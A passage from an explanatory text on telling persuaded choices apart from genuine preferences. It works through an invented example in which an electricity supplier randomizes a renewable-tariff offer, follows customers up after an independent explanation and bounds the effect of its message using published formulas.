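| Choice against the push | The person would choose the same without the push | She may be reacting against the pressure | What each person saw and chose |
| Behaviour after the push | Lasting satisfaction | Habit, reminders and hidden exits | Dated records from after the push ended |
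| Paying for or to avoid a message | Whether she welcomes the influence | Income and presentation affect the answer | Real choices involving money |
| Choice under opposed persuaders | A preference that doesn't depend on one side's influence | One side may be stronger | Random assignment to each message, both or neither |
| Stated preferences | What she thinks of content she might click on anyway | Flattery, and the way the question is asked | Survey answers linked to behaviour |
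| Meta-preferences | Which of her wants she would like to keep or change | Influence can change these too | Answers from before the influence began |
| Informed reconsideration | Endorsement | The explanation can be persuasive | An independent explanation and a free chance to change |

Choices that go against the persuasion, real payments, meta-preferences and informed reconsideration can all be evidence of what an individual values, and they are stronger evidence together. If a subscriber refuses two discounts, cancels and still doesn't want the plan after an independent explanation, resentment of a single screen is unlikely to explain the decision.

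Comparing responses to opposed messages usually describes only a population, because each person sees one message and we don't know how they would have responded to another. The same is true of the backward persuasion rate, which doesn't identify which accepters the message persuaded. Return visits and stated preferences can describe one person if there are enough observations, but with only a few, they too are more reliable when averaged across people.

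### A procedure for a dataset of persuasive messages

Suppose an electricity supplier offers 4,000 customers a renewable tariff that costs $5 more a month. The supplier wants to know how many of them prefer it. The steps below use invented numbers.

The dataset should record who wrote each message and why. The supplier earns more if customers switch, and it chose its message because that wording had won an earlier test. A consumer group that wants to keep bills low wrote a message against the tariff. The dataset should also include the exact wording, the price and the effort needed to refuse, and it should distinguish people who refused from people who never replied.

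**2. A randomly chosen group sees no message.** The supplier randomly divides its customers into four groups of 1,000 and gives everyone the same plain order form.

| Message | Customers who accept |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Supplier's message | 450 |
| Consumer group's message | 120 |
| Both messages | 230 |

If the supplier's message discouraged nobody from accepting, it caused 250 of the 450 acceptances in its group, or 56%. The supplier should count everyone it sent the message to, including those who didn't open it, because people who open such messages may already be interested.

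If only 60% opened the message, the effect of reading it is less certain. The formulas in Jun and Lee (2018), *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, imply that reading it would persuade between 31% and 81% of the customers who would otherwise refuse. This range again assumes that the message puts nobody off.

Sometimes a company has already sent its message without setting aside a comparison group. If it wrote only to customers with bills above $100, an analyst could compare people just above and just below that amount, though the result would apply only to customers near the cutoff. If it wrote to some regions earlier than others, the analyst could compare how acceptance changed in each, assuming that acceptance would have followed the same trend everywhere without the message.

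**3. Responses to opposed messages.** Even after the consumer group's message, 12% of customers accept, and even after the supplier's message, 55% refuse. The choices of the other 33% depend on which message they see. The group that saw both messages accepted at nearly the same rate as the group that saw neither, which suggests the messages roughly offset each other on average. But seeing both could still have moved some customers toward accepting and others toward refusing.

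**4. Follow up later.** After three months without messages, an independent adviser explains to a random half of each group how the messages were designed to influence customers and what each tariff costs. The supplier then asks everyone to choose a tariff again, with neither option preselected. Suppose that, among customers who heard no explanation, 29% of those who originally saw the supplier's message choose the renewable tariff, compared with 21% of those who saw no message. The gap has fallen from 25 percentage points to eight, so about two-thirds of the message's effect has gone. The rest could reflect something people learned, a new preference or habit. If the gap is much smaller among those who heard the explanation, the remaining effect probably depended on people not understanding the tactic or the alternatives.

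**5. Researchers can report bounds where the data can't determine the answer.** The table applies formulas from Jun and Lee and from Goldin and Reck to the original choices.

| | If messages push nobody the wrong way | If they may |
|---|---|---|
| Accepters in the supplier's group who would have refused without its message | 56% | 56% to 100% |
| Customers who would otherwise refuse but accept when sent the supplier's message | 31% | 31% to 56% |
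| All customers who prefer the tariff | 12% to 45% | 0% to 57% |

The last row also relies on Goldin and Reck's other assumptions, including that the messages didn't change which tariff people preferred. If customers learned something useful from the supplier's message, some of those it persuaded may now have a good reason to want the tariff. The supplier should then report their choices after the independent explanation as a separate result, not as their original preferences.

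If neither message pushed anyone away from the choice it argued for, the supplier can also draw conclusions about particular customers. The 120 who accepted after reading the case against the tariff probably prefer it, and the 550 who refused after reading the supplier's message probably don't. For each of the 450 who accepted after the supplier's message, the chance that they prefer the tariff could be anywhere from 27% to 100%.
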